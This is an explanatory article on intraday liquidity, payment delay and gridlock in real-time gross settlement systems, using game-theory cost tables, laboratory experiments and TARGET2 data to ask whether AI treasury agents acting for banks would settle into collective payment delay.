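# Would AI treasury agents reproduce liquidity hoarding and payment gridlock?

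## What are intraday liquidity, hoarding and gridlock?

Intraday liquidity is the money a bank can use during the day to make its payments. Banks need a great deal of it because most countries now settle large payments through a real-time gross settlement (RTGS) system, such as Fedwire in the United States or CHAPS in the United Kingdom. An RTGS system settles each payment between banks immediately, in full and irrevocably, in central bank money. In the first nine months of 2025, CHAPS carried about 209,000 payments a day, worth about £366 billion, according to the Bank of England's *Payment and settlement statistics*.

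Liquidity is costly, and a bank that waits for others to pay first can use their money instead of its own. If enough banks wait, payments stall. Central banks have worried about this since at least the 1990s, with human cash managers in mind. Part of those managers' job may now pass to treasury agents, which are software that decides or recommends how much liquidity a bank posts and when it releases its payments. It is an open question whether many such agents, each acting for its own bank, would also end up waiting for one another.

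### From netting to real-time settlement

Suppose bank A owes B 10, B owes C 10 and C owes A 10, and none of them holds any money at the central bank. Under end-of-day netting, the older arrangement, each bank settles only the difference between what it sends and what it receives. Here every difference is zero, so the three payments clear without any money.

Netting creates credit risk in the hours before the close. When B sees A's payment message in the morning, it may let its customer spend the 10 before A has paid anything. B is then in effect making A an unsecured loan. *Settlement bank behaviour and throughput rules*, a Bank of England paper, gives the credit risk in such loans as one of the main reasons for introducing RTGS. If A fails that afternoon, some netting systems would unwind the day by deleting every payment to and from A and recalculating the positions. B would lose the 10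 it expected from A but still owe C 10. Its net position had been zero, and it would now have to find 10 before the close or leave C short as well.

Payment values grew quickly in the 1980s and 1990s, and central banks became worried about this kind of contagion. Bech (2008), in *Intraday Liquidity Management*, counts three central banks with RTGS systems in 1985, sixteen in 1995 and ninety-three at the end of 2006.

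In an RTGS system, A sends its payment order and the system checks whether A has 10 in its account. If so, the central bank takes 10 from A's account and adds it to B's. The transfer is irrevocable and B can spend the money immediately. If A has too little, then depending on the system's design, the system rejects the order or holds it in a queue, or the central bank lends A the difference for part of the day. No payment has to be unwound later, since B never relies on money that has not arrived. But the ring no longer clears by itself, because each payment must be funded when it settles and nobody has the funds.

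Bech and Soramäki (2001), in *Gridlock Resolution in Payment Systems*, measured the price of this change by running several months of real Danish and Finnish payments through a simulator. Netting at the end of the day would have taken liquidity equal to 10.7 per cent of the day's payment value in Denmark and 4.3 per cent in Finland. Settling every payment immediately would have taken 37.2 and 27.4 per cent. (The payments were those that banks had actually chosen to send at those times, and with more or less liquidity to hand the banks might have timed them differently.)

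*Real-Time Gross Settlement Systems* (1997), by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), lists four sources of funds that a bank can use to cover its payments: its own balance at the central bank, credit from the central bank, loans from other banks, and incoming payments. Bech points out that own balances and central bank credit determine how much money the whole system has, while interbank loans and incoming payments only move it around. A bank pays for the first three sources in interest, in fees, or by tying up collateral it could have used elsewhere. Incoming payments cost it nothing, so it is tempted to wait for them before sending its own.

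Banks rely heavily on incoming payments to fund outgoing ones. Alexandrova Kabadjova, Badev and colleagues (2023), in *Intraday Liquidity Around the World*, studied nine jurisdictions between 2003 and 2020 and found that banks drew liquidity from their own balances and central bank credit equal to, on average, 15 per cent of the value they paid out. The figure varies widely between countries, with one unit of liquidity supporting 13 units of payments in the United Kingdom but only 2.5 in Denmark.

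### One loan in the ring

Now suppose the central bank lends A 10 units. A pays B, B uses the 10 units to pay C, C uses them to pay A, and A repays the loan. Ten units of liquidity have settled thirty units of payments, and every bank ends with the balance it started with. The result is the same whichever of the three banks takes the loan.

B and C recycled liquidity, which means they used money they had just received to make their own payments. This is harmless, and RTGS would be prohibitively expensive without it. According to *The Timing and Funding of CHAPS Sterling Payments* (Becher, Galbiati and Tudela, 2008), the problem starts when a bank holds back a payment it could make because it expects money to come in.

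Free riding means posting too little liquidity, or delaying payments, in order to use what others post. Suppose all three banks could borrow from the central bank, but B and C choose not to because they expect A to do it. The payments still go through, but A bears the whole cost of the loan. An outsider would have a hard time telling this from a case in which B and C aren't free riding, because the record of payments is the same in both. Diehl (2012), in *Measuring Free-Riding in LVPS*, a Bundesbank presentation on large-value payment systems, describes one measure that labels a bank a free rider if its share of the liquidity used is larger than the share it provides. B and C each make a third of the payments and provide none of the liquidity, so the measure would label them free riders even if each had paid as soon as it could. Diehl therefore wants the reasons for a bank's score examined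 before anyone calls it a free rider.

A bank's size can also make hoarding harder to identify. Denbee, Garratt and Zimmerman (2014), in *Variations in liquidity provision in real-time payment systems*, found that smaller banks in CHAPS tend to provide more liquidity relative to their payments than larger ones. The BIS raises the possibility that larger banks have a steadier balance of incoming and outgoing payments. A bank in that position needs less liquidity of its own, even if it isn't hoarding.

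Liquidity hoarding means holding back available money while payments are due, as a precaution or to save cost. Suppose A borrows 10 and pays B, but B keeps the money instead of paying C, in case it has to make an urgent payment later in the day. Only 10 of the 30 has settled, C has nothing to pay with, and A is stuck with a loan it expected to repay within minutes. B may have a good reason, since banks routinely hold some money back for unexpected payments. Unlike a free rider, which tries to avoid having to provide the money, a hoarder already has it, though a bank can do both on the same day.

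Hoarding does damage even when there is enough money in total. BIS illustrates this with two imaginary systems of four banks. Both systems have the same payments to make and opening balances that total 100. One bank falls short when each starts with 25, but when a single bank holds all 100, the other three cannot pay and the system is in gridlock.

Gridlock is a state in which payments wait for one another although a small injection of liquidity, or offsetting them, would settle them. The ring before the loan is the simplest case. Bech and Soramäki give an exact version. There is a gridlock if the queue contains some group of payments that could settle simultaneously and leave every bank with

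balance − payments sent + payments received ≥ 0,

while respecting the order in which each bank wants its payments to go. In the ring that sum is 0 − 10 + 10 = 0 for all three banks, so the system could settle the payments as a block with no new money. If no such group exists, the queue is a deadlock. Change B's debt to C from 10 to 20 and the ring becomes one: settling everything together would leave B at 0 − 20 + 10 = −10, and somebody has to bring in more money.

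Computers are good at resolving this mechanical kind of gridlock. When Bech and Soramäki cut liquidity in the Danish simulation to the minimum needed for netting, the system spent more than 60 per cent of the day in gridlock. When they added an algorithm that searched the queue for payments to settle together, gridlock disappeared and only deadlocks remained. *How Banks Create Gridlock to Save Liquidity*, a Bank of Canada study, shows that participants in the Canadian system exploit its gridlock-resolution arrangement to use less liquidity, so a full queue is weak evidence that anything has gone wrong.

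However, the algorithm can only work on payments in the central queue, and many large banks hold payments in their own queues before submitting them. Suppose each bank in the ring could start the chain by borrowing 10 on its credit line, but holds its payment back in the hope that another will go first. The central queue is then empty, even though the banks have access to plenty of liquidity. BIS calls this "self-imposed gridlock". Treasury agents could plausibly create this form of gridlock, since it comes entirely from decisions about borrowing and timing.

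### The cash manager's two decisions

A cash manager at each bank makes those decisions. *AI Agents for Cash Management in Payment Systems* (Aldasoro and Desai, 2025) reduces the job to choosing how much liquidity to secure against collateral at the start of the day and how fast to release payments after that. The manager makes both choices without knowing exactly what customers will ask for or when other banks will pay.

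The two choices depend on each other. If A posts 10 at the opening, it can pay B at any time, but if it posts nothing, it has to wait for C. A study that fixes the opening liquidity and looks only at timing, or does the reverse, could therefore miss much of the problem. How much a bank should post and how long it should wait depend on what liquidity and delay cost it, and on what it expects the other banks to do.

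Aldasoro and Desai note that banks already use rule-based algorithms for routine liquidity management and for small payments that are not urgent. Treasury agents would also make harder decisions, and there are two main ways to build one.

A learning agent forms its policy by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. Its developers express the costs of liquidity and delay as numbers and run the agent through many simulated days, during which it shifts towards choices that have cost less. Aldasoro and Desai compare this to teaching a child about payments from scratch. A language-model agent uses a general language model, of the kind behind ChatGPT, to decide from a written description of the account balance, the queued payments and the chance of an urgent payment later. It needs no special training in payments and can give its reasons in words.

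A learning agent and a language-model agent could delay payments for different reasons. A learning agent would delay because doing so cost less in its simulated days, given how the other agents behaved in them. A language-model agent might delay on its first morning because holding some money back sounds like what a prudent cash manager does. Aldasoro and Desai tested a language model as the cash manager of a single bank, with no other agents to respond to it, and left gridlock among several agents to future work.

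How much any of this matters depends on how much the software may do without a person. Aldasoro and Desai set out five levels:

- **Tool.** The software sends alerts and answers balance queries. The cash manager makes every decision.
- **Assistant.** It recommends an action, such as a transfer of liquidity, and a person carries it out.
- **Operator.** It carries out fixed procedures unprompted, for example releasing non-urgent payments under set rules.
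- **Actor.** It changes payment priorities or the liquidity strategy as conditions change, within risk limits that the cash manager sets.
- **Agent.** It runs the whole process, with minimal oversight.

"Agent" is the top level on this scale, but "treasury agent" in the broader sense covers every level from assistant up. An assistant cannot delay a payment itself, but its advice has much the same effect if staff approve whatever it suggests. An operator follows rules that people wrote, so a habit of paying late most likely comes from those people. Actors and agents choose the timing strategy themselves.

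### What would count as reproducing the problem

Treasury agents would reproduce the problem if they consistently chose to delay payments or post too little liquidity without being told to, and if all of them had higher costs as a result than if everyone had paid early.

"Settled" means that the agents keep delaying after they have had time to learn or to respond to one another, so one bad morning does not count. The condition includes a comparison of costs because some delay is sensible. Becher and colleagues cite a model in which most payment requests arrive in the afternoon and central bank credit costs more than waiting, so the efficient outcome is to wait. Every bank must also lose. If B's agent gained by relying on liquidity from A and C, that would be free riding, and a supervisor might well object, but it would not be the collective failure at issue here.

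The last condition separates the agents' own behaviour from their owners' policy. Holding payments until the afternoon counts as an agent's own behaviour if it was told only to keep its bank's costs low and discovered for itself that paying late does this, but not if its written instructions required the delay. Some cases will be hard to classify, such as an agent instructed to show "prudence" and left to work out what that means.

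Similar behaviour among treasury agents is not enough to cause hoarding or gridlock. PYMNTS's *What Happens When 10,000 Treasury Agents Make the Same Decision?* (2026), an article about corporate treasury departments, reports a Bundesbank warning that agents trained on similar models towards similar objectives could create "herd behavior". But if those agents all paid at nine in the morning, their similarity would help an RTGS system.

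In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player gains by changing only its own choice. Every player may still be worse off than under some other set of choices, which is how three sensible banks can each hold back a payment of 10 all day.

Agents could also meet the test without being in an equilibrium. If B's agent delays its payment out of caution when paying at once would have been cheaper for B, it has made a mistake, and B can gain by correcting it whatever the other banks do. If the delay is an equilibrium, an agent that started paying early on its own would only raise B's costs, while A and C used B's liquidity to make their own payments.

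## When does it pay a bank to delay its payments?

Whether a bank saves money by waiting depends largely on how the central bank charges for intraday credit. Bech and Garratt (2003) showed this in *The intraday liquidity management game*, using a model of two banks and a single day. Bech later presented the same game as cost tables simple enough to work through by hand.

### Two banks and two dollars

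At dawn, banks A and B each receive an order to pay $1 to a customer of the other. Each can send the payment in the morning or hold it until the afternoon, and must choose without knowing what the other will do. Both start with nothing in their central bank accounts, so a bank that pays before it receives anything has to borrow. Holding a payment overnight would require so much compensation and do so much damage to a bank's reputation that the banks send any remaining payments in the afternoon.

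Delay costs a bank D per dollar per period, because customers may demand compensation or take their business elsewhere. The bank weighs this against the cost of liquidity, which is C per period for collateral, F for an overdraft fee, or ρ for holding its own balance where the central bank doesn't lend. The table shows what one bank pays in each case if delay costs 2 cents and liquidity costs 5 cents.

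| Central bank credit | Both pay early | It pays early, the other waits | It waits, the other pays early | Both wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0 | 0 | D = 2 | D = 2 |
| Against collateral | C = 5 | 2C = 10 | D = 2 | C + D = 7 |
| For a fee | 0 | F = 5 | D = 2 | D = 2 |
| None | ρ = 5 | ρ = 5 | D = 2 | ρ + D = 7 |

When credit is free, waiting costs 2 and saves nothing, so paying early is a dominant strategy, meaning it is cheaper whatever the other bank does. Most of the first central banks to adopt RTGS lent for free. Banks had no reason to economise on credit, and the size of their overdrafts surprised many central banks, which would have borne the loss if an overdrawn bank had failed. Because of that risk, almost all central banks now reject unlimited free credit.

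### Credit against collateral

Most central banks outside the United States provide interest-free intraday credit against collateral, so C is the cost of tying up that collateral.

If A and B both pay in the morning, each borrows $1, receives $1 by noon and repays its loan, at a cost of 5. If A pays in the morning and B waits, A receives nothing by noon and must keep its loan through the afternoon, which raises its cost to 10. B can use A's dollar to make its own payment, so its only cost is 2 for the delay. If both wait, each incurs 2 for the delay and 5 for borrowing in the afternoon, a total of 7.

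If B pays early, A's cost is 5 cents if it also pays early and 2 cents if it waits. If B waits, A's cost is 10 cents if it pays early and 7 cents if it also waits. Waiting therefore saves A 3 cents whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both wait and bear a cost of 7 cents each, when it would have been 5 cents each if both had paid early. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual cooperation. It arises whenever C is greater than D. If D is greater than C, each bank does better by paying early whatever the other does, so there is no dilemma.

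Splitting each bank's cost into morning and afternoon makes the cause easier to see. In the morning, a bank pays either C to borrow or D to wait. In the afternoon, it also pays C if the other bank delayed, regardless of what it did itself. B's delay therefore costs A 5 cents, which B has no reason to take into account. A also gains nothing from a better forecast of B's behaviour, because no forecast would change A's choice.

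Adding banks or periods doesn't stop the delay. Bech finds that delay is still the dominant strategy with three banks, each owing money to the other two. With a third period, the evening, two banks both wait until then and pay 9 each, a self-imposed gridlock.

The result depends on collateral costing more the longer a bank uses it. Merrouche and Schanz (2008), in *Banks' Intraday Liquidity Management during Operational Outages*, report that CHAPS banks, almost without exception, posted all their collateral before the system opened, for the entire day. Such a bank has already incurred the cost by the time it decides when to pay, so delaying a payment recovers none of it.

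Merrouche and Schanz therefore built a different model. Each of two banks first posts zero, one or two units of collateral for the day, and has one ordinary payment to make. A second, urgent payment may come up in the afternoon. A bank that posted two units can cover both payments, so it makes the ordinary one at once because its own systems might fail later. A bank that posted one unit may want to keep it for the urgent payment, unless it expects to receive money from the other bank in the morning.

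When collateral is expensive and urgent payments are costly to delay, both banks post one unit, and there are two equilibria, one in which both pay in the morning and one in which neither does. The second is worse for both because a delayed payment may fail if a system breaks down. Banks that delay in this case are hoarding as a precaution, and each would pay in the morning if it trusted the other to do the same.

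Anyone who tests treasury agents in a simulated payment system has to choose between these two ways of charging for collateral. An agent can save money by delaying payments if the simulation charges by the hour, but only by posting less collateral if it charges once at the opening.

### Credit for a fee

The United States has charged a fee for intraday overdrafts since 1994. In the model, a bank pays a fee of F per dollar if its account is overdrawn at the end of a period. If both banks pay in the morning, their payments cancel out by noon and neither owes a fee. If both wait, the payments cancel out in the afternoon and each bank bears only the delay cost of 2. If only one bank pays in the morning, it is overdrawn at noon and owes a fee of 5.

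Paying early is still dominant if F is less than D. If F is greater, as in the example, there are two equilibria, one in which both banks pay early and one in which both wait. Each bank should do what it expects the other to do. This costs it 0 instead of 2 if the other pays early, and 2 instead of 5 if the other waits.

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story of Rousseau's. A group of hunters can catch a deer if everyone stays at their post, but any of them can leave to chase a passing hare. The deer is worth more, but a hunter can catch the hare without the others' help. Waiting is like chasing the hare, because it costs 2 whatever the other bank does.

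A's best choice now depends on how likely it thinks B is to delay. Call that probability q. Paying early costs A the fee F if B delays and nothing if B pays, so the expected cost is qF. Waiting costs D for certain. A should pay early if

qF < D, or q < D/F.

In the example D/F is 2/5, so A should pay early only if it thinks the chance that B will delay is below 40 per cent. Waiting costs 2, while paying early has an expected cost of 1.5 if that chance is 30 per cent and 2.5 if it is 50 per cent. If B reasons in the same way, either belief can be self-fulfilling. Two banks that trust each other will pay early and so keep that trust, while banks that distrust each other will each see the other wait.

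Equilibrium analysis alone doesn't determine which of these happens. One common way to choose between equilibria is risk dominance, a concept from the game theorists Harsanyi and Selten. In a symmetric game with two players and two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action is best when the other player is equally likely to take either action. Setting q = 1/2 in the condition above shows that early payment is risk-dominant if F < 2D. With F at 5 and D at 2, waiting is risk-dominant. If the central bank cut the fee to 3, early payment would become risk-dominant, and A would pay early unless it thought B was more than 67 per cent likely to delay. Both equilibria would still exist, though, so two banks with a long record of paying late could continue to do so.

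The model makes early payment look slightly safer than it was in practice, because it checks balances only at noon and at the close. *Quantifying the Benefits of a Liquidity-Saving Mechanism* (Atalay, Martin and McAndrews, 2010) describes a Fedwire fee on a bank's average overdraft during the day. A bank that paid at nine and received its money at eleven would have owed a fee for the two hours in between, so a bank gained slightly by paying second, even when both paid in the morning.

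The American system now combines collateral and fees. In 2008 the Federal Reserve Board approved a policy of free overdrafts for banks that back them with collateral and a charge of 50 basis points (half a per cent) for overdrafts without it. A bank with spare collateral should therefore find credit cheap and pay early. Yet according to the Dallas Fed's *Discussion of 'An Efficient Liquidity Savings Mechanism'* (2026), some banks reportedly try to avoid overdrafts, even though the large banks have substantial collateral, because they worry that regulators or others will read the borrowing as a bad sign or because they find the process cumbersome. The relevant values of C and F in the table are therefore the costs the bank perceives, which can be well above the official price. A treasury agent told to stay out of overdraft would act as if F were very high, whatever the central bank charged.

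### No credit at all

From 1987 until the autumn of 1999, Switzerland ran an RTGS system without lending to banks during the day. Without such loans, a bank has to hold its own money at the central bank and loses the interest it could have earned elsewhere. If the lost interest costs more than delay, each bank wants to do the opposite of the other. If B pays early, A should wait and use B's dollar, which costs A 2 instead of 5, but if B waits, A should pay early, which costs it 5 instead of 7.

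There are again two equilibria in which one bank pays early and the other uses that money to make its own payment. Each bank prefers the one in which the other pays early. They could decide who goes first by tossing a coin, taking turns, or announcing their plans in advance. In a third equilibrium, each bank chooses at random, paying early with probability D/ρ, or 40 per cent. Both would then wait on 36 per cent of days, and each bank's average cost would be 5, the same as if it paid early every day.

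When one bank pays early and the other waits, the waiting bank free rides, but the two together spend 7 cents, compared with 10 if both pay early. The early payer spends 5 cents in either case. By the standard used earlier, agents that settled into these roles would not have reproduced the collective failure, even if one of them never paid first.

The Swiss banks started paying earlier once the Swiss National Bank began to lend. Bech cites an estimate that the share of value settled by noon rose from a third to a half.

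### When the other bank's money may not come

So far B has always had a payment to make and been able to make it. In the fee game, the 40 per cent threshold covers every reason B's dollar might not arrive in the morning, including deliberate delay.

Suppose each bank has a probability ω of a technical fault that prevents it from paying until noon. Even if B intends to pay early, there is a probability ω that it can't. Bech shows that once ω exceeds D/F, which is the same 40 per cent, waiting is the only equilibrium and also the efficient outcome. A similar limit applies if B may not have received any order from its customers. If the chance that B has one at dawn is below 60 per cent, A should wait whether or not B would pay it early.

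Waiting can also be efficient when orders are uncertain, if most business arrives late in the day. Under a fee, it is efficient when D is less than F multiplied by the chance that a bank has no order at dawn and by the chance that one arrives at noon. If those chances are 70 and 80 per cent, the product is 2.8 cents, more than the 2 cents that delay costs. It is then better for both banks to hold their morning payments and let them cancel against the afternoon's.

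Under collateral, the possibility of faults makes delay an equilibrium over a wider range, since banks now wait whenever D is less than C/(1 − ω). It also makes delay less wasteful. With C at 5 and D at 2, both banks are better off if both wait once ω rises above 2/7, or about 29 per cent, so the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

Faults are much rarer than that. Merrouche and Schanz list eight outages at the five largest CHAPS banks in 2007, lasting between 16 minutes and just under two and a half hours. In practice, banks mostly have to decide how to respond to an outage that has already begun. The affected bank took about 150 per cent longer than usual to receive £1 billion from the others during a morning outage, and about 20 per cent longer during an afternoon one. Leaving out the two longest and two shortest outages reduces the morning figure to 48 per cent, so the exact figure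 is uncertain, but the difference between morning and afternoon remains.

Their model predicts this. In the morning, banks don't yet know what urgent payments they will have to make, so they hold back money from a bank that can't return it. By the afternoon they know, and have less reason to delay. Payments between the healthy banks hardly changed during the outages. If the other banks had kept paying the bank with the outage, it would have absorbed money that the rest of the system needed. A treasury agent that always paid as early as possible would therefore handle an outage badly.

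Some economists treat such risks, more than the cost of credit, as the main reason for delay. Nellen (2015), in *Collateralised liquidity, two-part tariff and settlement coordination*, assumes that when intraday credit is free but requires collateral, banks decide when to pay mainly on the basis of settlement risk, the risk that the other bank pays late or never. Which equilibria exist then depends on how the central bank designs its lending facility and what collateral it accepts.

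### When one bank owes more

Real banks rarely owe each other equal amounts. Bech considers a case in which B has two $1 payments to make to A, and A still has one to make to B. Under collateral, with the same costs as before, both banks again delay everything. A pays 7, compared with 5 if all three payments had gone out early, while B pays 14 instead of 15. B is better off in this example when everyone delays because it would have to borrow more than A to pay early.

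The total cost is still higher when both banks delay, at 21 cents against 20 when both pay early. But this is no longer a dilemma for both banks, and B would have no reason to join an agreement to pay early unless A compensated it. The cheapest arrangement is for A to pay early and B to send one payment in the morning and one in the afternoon, for a total of 17 cents.

Under a fee, only two of the three payments can offset each other. B always holds back its second payment, and the banks play the stag hunt with the other two. If they both pay early, A's cost is 0 and B's is 7. If they don't, the costs are 2 and 9. An observer who saw B's second payment queued all morning could easily mistake it for part of the problem, but B would hold it back in the better equilibrium too.

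### The cost of delay is hard to observe

In every regime except free credit, the outcome depends on whether D exceeds the cost of liquidity. Central banks publish F, and one can estimate C from market rates. Bech does this by comparing American interbank loans with and without collateral, and arrives at 12 to 15 basis points a year. D has no market price. Bech says that little is known about what banks lose when they settle late, and Atalay and colleagues call delay costs "impossible to observe directly".

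D also varies between payments. The Dallas Fed discussion gives the example of margin payments on derivatives, which must arrive at precise moments, whereas a customer can typically pay a manufacturer's invoice at any time within 30 days. A bank knows which of its payments are urgent, but the operator of the payment system may not. Some recent designs are meant to get this information from the banks. *Auction-based liquidity saving mechanisms* (2025), for instance, proposes an auction in which banks reveal what liquidity is worth to them.

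Atalay and colleagues estimated D indirectly, from Fedwire data for the first half of 2007. Their model has many banks, some with a time-critical payment and others with one they can delay without penalty. Some banks start the morning with extra money and others with a shortfall. The data don't identify the time-critical payments, so the researchers tried a broad and a narrow definition. Under both, banks made about four fifths of these payments after noon. This pattern fitted an equilibrium in which only the banks with extra money pay early, which exists only if D is roughly 60 to 85 per cent of the cost of borrowing.

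The cost per payment is small. At the fee of 36 basis points a year then in force, borrowing $1 million for four hours, the average length of an overdraft, cost about $1.66. Delaying the same payment would have cost between $1.00 and $1.41. Across the whole system, however, one version of the estimate has Fedwire banks bearing costs of $2.88 million a day, of which overdraft fees made up only about $500,000.

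If D were 60 to 85 per cent of F for every payment, Bech's two-bank game would be a stag hunt in which early payment is risk-dominant. But half the value on Fedwire in 2006 settled after 4:15 p.m. Banks may have been stuck in the worse equilibrium, in which they all delay. Or many payments may cost nothing to delay, in which case D/F is zero and the slightest doubt that the other bank will pay early is a reason to wait. This would be consistent with the figures from Atalay and colleagues, who put the share of banks with a time-critical payment at between a third and two thirds.

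The estimate is inferred from the timing of banks' payments on the assumption that banks minimise costs, so it can't be used to check whether they do. Some of the payments it counts as delayed may have been for orders that only arrived in the afternoon.

Anyone building a treasury agent has to choose a value for D, the cost of delay. A designer who charges 5 for collateral and 2 for delay in each period has set up a prisoner's dilemma. If the agents then delay, the experiment shows that they can find the cheaper option. Whether a real bank's agents would also delay depends on that bank's costs.

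### What follows for any agent that minimises cost

The table applies whether a person or an AI agent makes the bank's decisions. When collateral costs C per period and C exceeds D, any agent that minimises its own bank's costs will delay payments, and a more capable agent will do so more reliably.

Where the central bank charges a fee above D, an agent's capability does much less to determine whether it delays. Two equally capable agents could end up in different equilibria because they expect different behaviour from others. With the example's costs, a learning agent would learn to wait if its training partners delayed on more than 40 per cent of mornings, and to pay if they delayed less often. A language-model agent would start with expectations from its training text and instructions. Bech and Garratt assume that banks care only about average cost, but find that most of their results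 also hold for risk-averse banks.

The prediction of delay assumes that each agent counts only its own bank's costs. An agent that gave equal weight to the other bank's costs would pay early, because delaying saves its own bank 3 cents but costs the other bank 5. The game is also played only once, with no record of past behaviour and no future dealings to consider, whereas real banks deal with each other every day. The basic model also leaves out rules that many payment systems have, such as queues that offset payments against each other, higher charges for late payments, and targets for how much a bank must send by noon.

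The game assumes that banks start the day with empty accounts. A bank with plenty of idle money doesn't need to borrow, so even a small D should make it pay at once. Nellen, Schumacher and Strasser found in *Settlement liquidity in SIC* that abundant balances in the Swiss system made payments settle sooner after banks released them. But banks did not release payments any earlier, and the shorter queues led them to release payments later. This is consistent with the game if most Swiss payments cost nothing to delay. If delay did cost the banks something, the people managing these payments were not minimising costs in the way the model assumes.

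## Do banks run by people hoard liquidity and delay?

People who play a payment game in the laboratory often end up delaying together, although they are less prone to it than some simple mechanical rules. Real banks also send many payments late in the day and slow down further under stress. It is harder to show that they delay in order to use one another's liquidity, because habitual late payment can look the same in the data as calculated delay.

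### Students as banks

In *Disruptions in large value payment systems* (2010), Abbink, Bosman and colleagues had 434 students at the University of Amsterdam play a version of the fee game. Most played in fixed groups of five equal banks, for three parts of 30 rounds each. In every round, a player chose X, which stood for paying in the morning, or Y, for paying in the afternoon. The instructions never mentioned banks or payments.

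A player who chose Y always earned 2. A player who chose X earned 5 if the other four also chose X, and 2 less for each one who chose Y, so a player who chose X alone lost 3. To imitate technical faults, the computer forced each player into Y with a known probability. The others saw the Y but could not tell whether the player had chosen it.

In the earlier notation, F is 2 and D is 0.75, so the threshold is again D/F, or 37.5 per cent. X earns more on average as long as each of the other four pays late less often than that, for whatever reason.

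The more often faults occur, the less deliberate delay it takes to make waiting the better choice. At a fault rate of 15 per cent, X is better if the others delay deliberately on fewer than about 26 per cent of the occasions when they are free to choose. At 30 per cent, that limit drops to about 11 per cent. At 45 per cent, faults alone exceed the threshold, and everyone should wait.

The table shows the average percentage of groups in which everyone who was free to choose made the same choice.

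| Group | Fault rate in parts 1, 2 and 3 | All early | All late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five equal banks | 15, 30, 15 | 56, 40, 97 | 19, 42, 0 |
| Five equal banks | 30, 15, 30 | 11, 76, 24 | 66, 8, 60 |
| Five equal banks | 15, 45, 15 | 53, 1, 80 | 30, 91, 11 |
| Five equal banks | 45, 15, 45 | 1, 86, 1 | 86, 6, 91 |
| One large, three small | 15, 30, 15 | 73, 64, 93 | 9, 24, 4 |
| One large, three small | 30, 15, 30 | 44, 87, 60 | 23, 1, 22 |

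The groups that began at 30 per cent are the clearest case of collective failure. Early payment was still an equilibrium and would have earned 2.6 on average, yet about two thirds of these groups settled for 2. In a pilot without faults, everyone paid early.

Abbink and colleagues conclude that a group moving towards late payment doesn't easily return to paying early, because somebody has to pay early alone and take the loss. This is true within each part of the experiment, but groups recovered well between parts. When the fault rate fell from 45 to 15 per cent, the share paying early rose from 1 to 86 per cent, compared with 50-odd per cent in groups that started at 15. All five players had read the same new instructions, which gave them a chance to start again together.

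Groups with one large bank, as if two of the five had merged, paid early more often in most comparisons. The small banks tended to follow the large one. When the large bank had just paid early, the small banks that were free to choose did the same about 90 per cent of the time. After one late payment by the large bank, 83 per cent still paid early, perhaps because they assumed a fault had caused the delay. The share paying early fell to 63 per cent after two late payments in a row, 39 per cent after three and 20 per cent after four.

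Abbink and colleagues suggest that the person running the large bank may feel more responsible for the group. But the large bank also risks less by paying early. If everyone else delays, it loses 1, while a small bank would lose 3. So even an agent with no sense of responsibility would have more reason to pay early as the large bank than as a small one.

To find out how players were making their choices, the researchers simulated groups that followed simple rules. When each player made the choice that would have been best against the others' choices in the previous round, groups drifted into late payment within a few rounds, even with a fault rate of only 15 per cent. Two late payments among the other four players are enough to make paying late (Y) the better reply, and at a 15 per cent fault rate, faults alone produce two or more in about 11 per cent of rounds. Groups whose players copied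 whoever had earned the most failed in much the same way.

A more tolerant rule came closest to the students' behaviour, though it fitted the groups with a large bank poorly. Under this rule, a player keeps paying early as long as doing so would have made any profit in the previous round. The player stops only when at least three of the others pay late. With a fault rate of 15 per cent, faults cause this in about 1 per cent of rounds. The students apparently tolerated earning 1 when they could have had 2, and this kept many groups in the better equilibrium.

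### Adding a central bank

In *Central bank intervention in large value payment systems*, Heemeijer and Heijmans (2015) ran the same game with 61 groups of five students, over 52 rounds and with a fault rate of 25 per cent. Players made their choice before learning whether a fault had overridden it. In the basic version, they chose to pay early 55 per cent of the time. Nearly every group settled on one of the two equilibria, with about half in each.

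One variant imitated a bailout by giving every player 3 instead of 2 when all five paid late, and early choices fell to 16 per cent. Another punished collective delay by cutting that payoff to 1, and early choices rose from 46 per cent in the first half of the session to 70 per cent in the second. The penalty kept some groups from reaching the bad equilibrium but did little for those already in it, because a player still earns 1 by paying late when everyone else does and loses 3 by paying early.

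In another variant, players learned which late payments were due to faults. Heemeijer and Heijmans expected this to help, but early choices fell to 38 per cent. They suggest that players in the basic version could give a late payer the benefit of the doubt, but in this variant they could see that some delays were deliberate. This result is fragile because groups tend to settle on one choice and stay there, so a gap of 17 percentage points amounts to two or three groups out of fifteen. The bailout's effect is more secure, as it amounts to about six groups.

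Both experiments differed considerably from work in a bank's treasury. The students played for around €20 each, knew exactly what delay cost and had no customers. Neither experiment tested the collateral game, in which delay is the dominant strategy. The researchers also removed every mention of payments, and with it any habits and conventions that real cash managers bring to the job.

### Ordinary days in the euro area

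Real payment data include those habits, but researchers have to infer why a payment was late. Craig, Salakhova and Saldias (2018), in *Payments delay*, studied TARGET2, the euro area's RTGS system at the time, between June 2008 and December 2014. They counted a payment as delayed if it took more than five minutes to settle after entering the system. On average, about 15 per cent of daily interbank and customer payments were delayed.

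If bank C pays bank A late and A then pays C late, A may be retaliating, or it may lack the money it expected. Both banks may also be reacting to an event the researchers can't see. To separate these cases, Craig and colleagues used C's delays to banks other than A to predict C's delays to A, and then checked how A responded. They did this for 25 days, some calm and some stressful.

Banks showed almost no retaliation. The estimated effect was below 0.3 per cent on most days and averaged about 0.1 per cent. A shortage of incoming money mattered more, but banks typically passed on only a few per cent of the delayed value, so most delays soon died out. Both effects were larger on four days with extreme delays. On some of those days, more than 90 per cent of payments were late for a time.

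TARGET2 also lets a bank cap what it pays to a particular counterparty, which would be an obvious way to discipline a free rider. Only 24 of more than 1,700 banks used these limits, and some seem only to have tried them out. Banks also did not single out large payments for delay, although delaying those would have saved the most liquidity.

Craig and colleagues suggest that banks decide in the morning how much liquidity to provide and then let a largely mechanical process run. They offer this as a hypothesis for others to test.

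Banks could delay many payments deliberately without the delay showing up in the data. If a bank sends a payment at seven and asks the system to process it at ten, the study measures delay only from ten. If the bank keeps the payment in its own queue until the afternoon, the study doesn't count the hours before it enters the system. The main estimates also cover only the previous hour, so they would miss a bank that responded to a late payer by posting less liquidity the following week. The study is good evidence against retaliation from one payment to the next, but it can't rule out the self-imposed gridlock described earlier.

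### Measures of free riding

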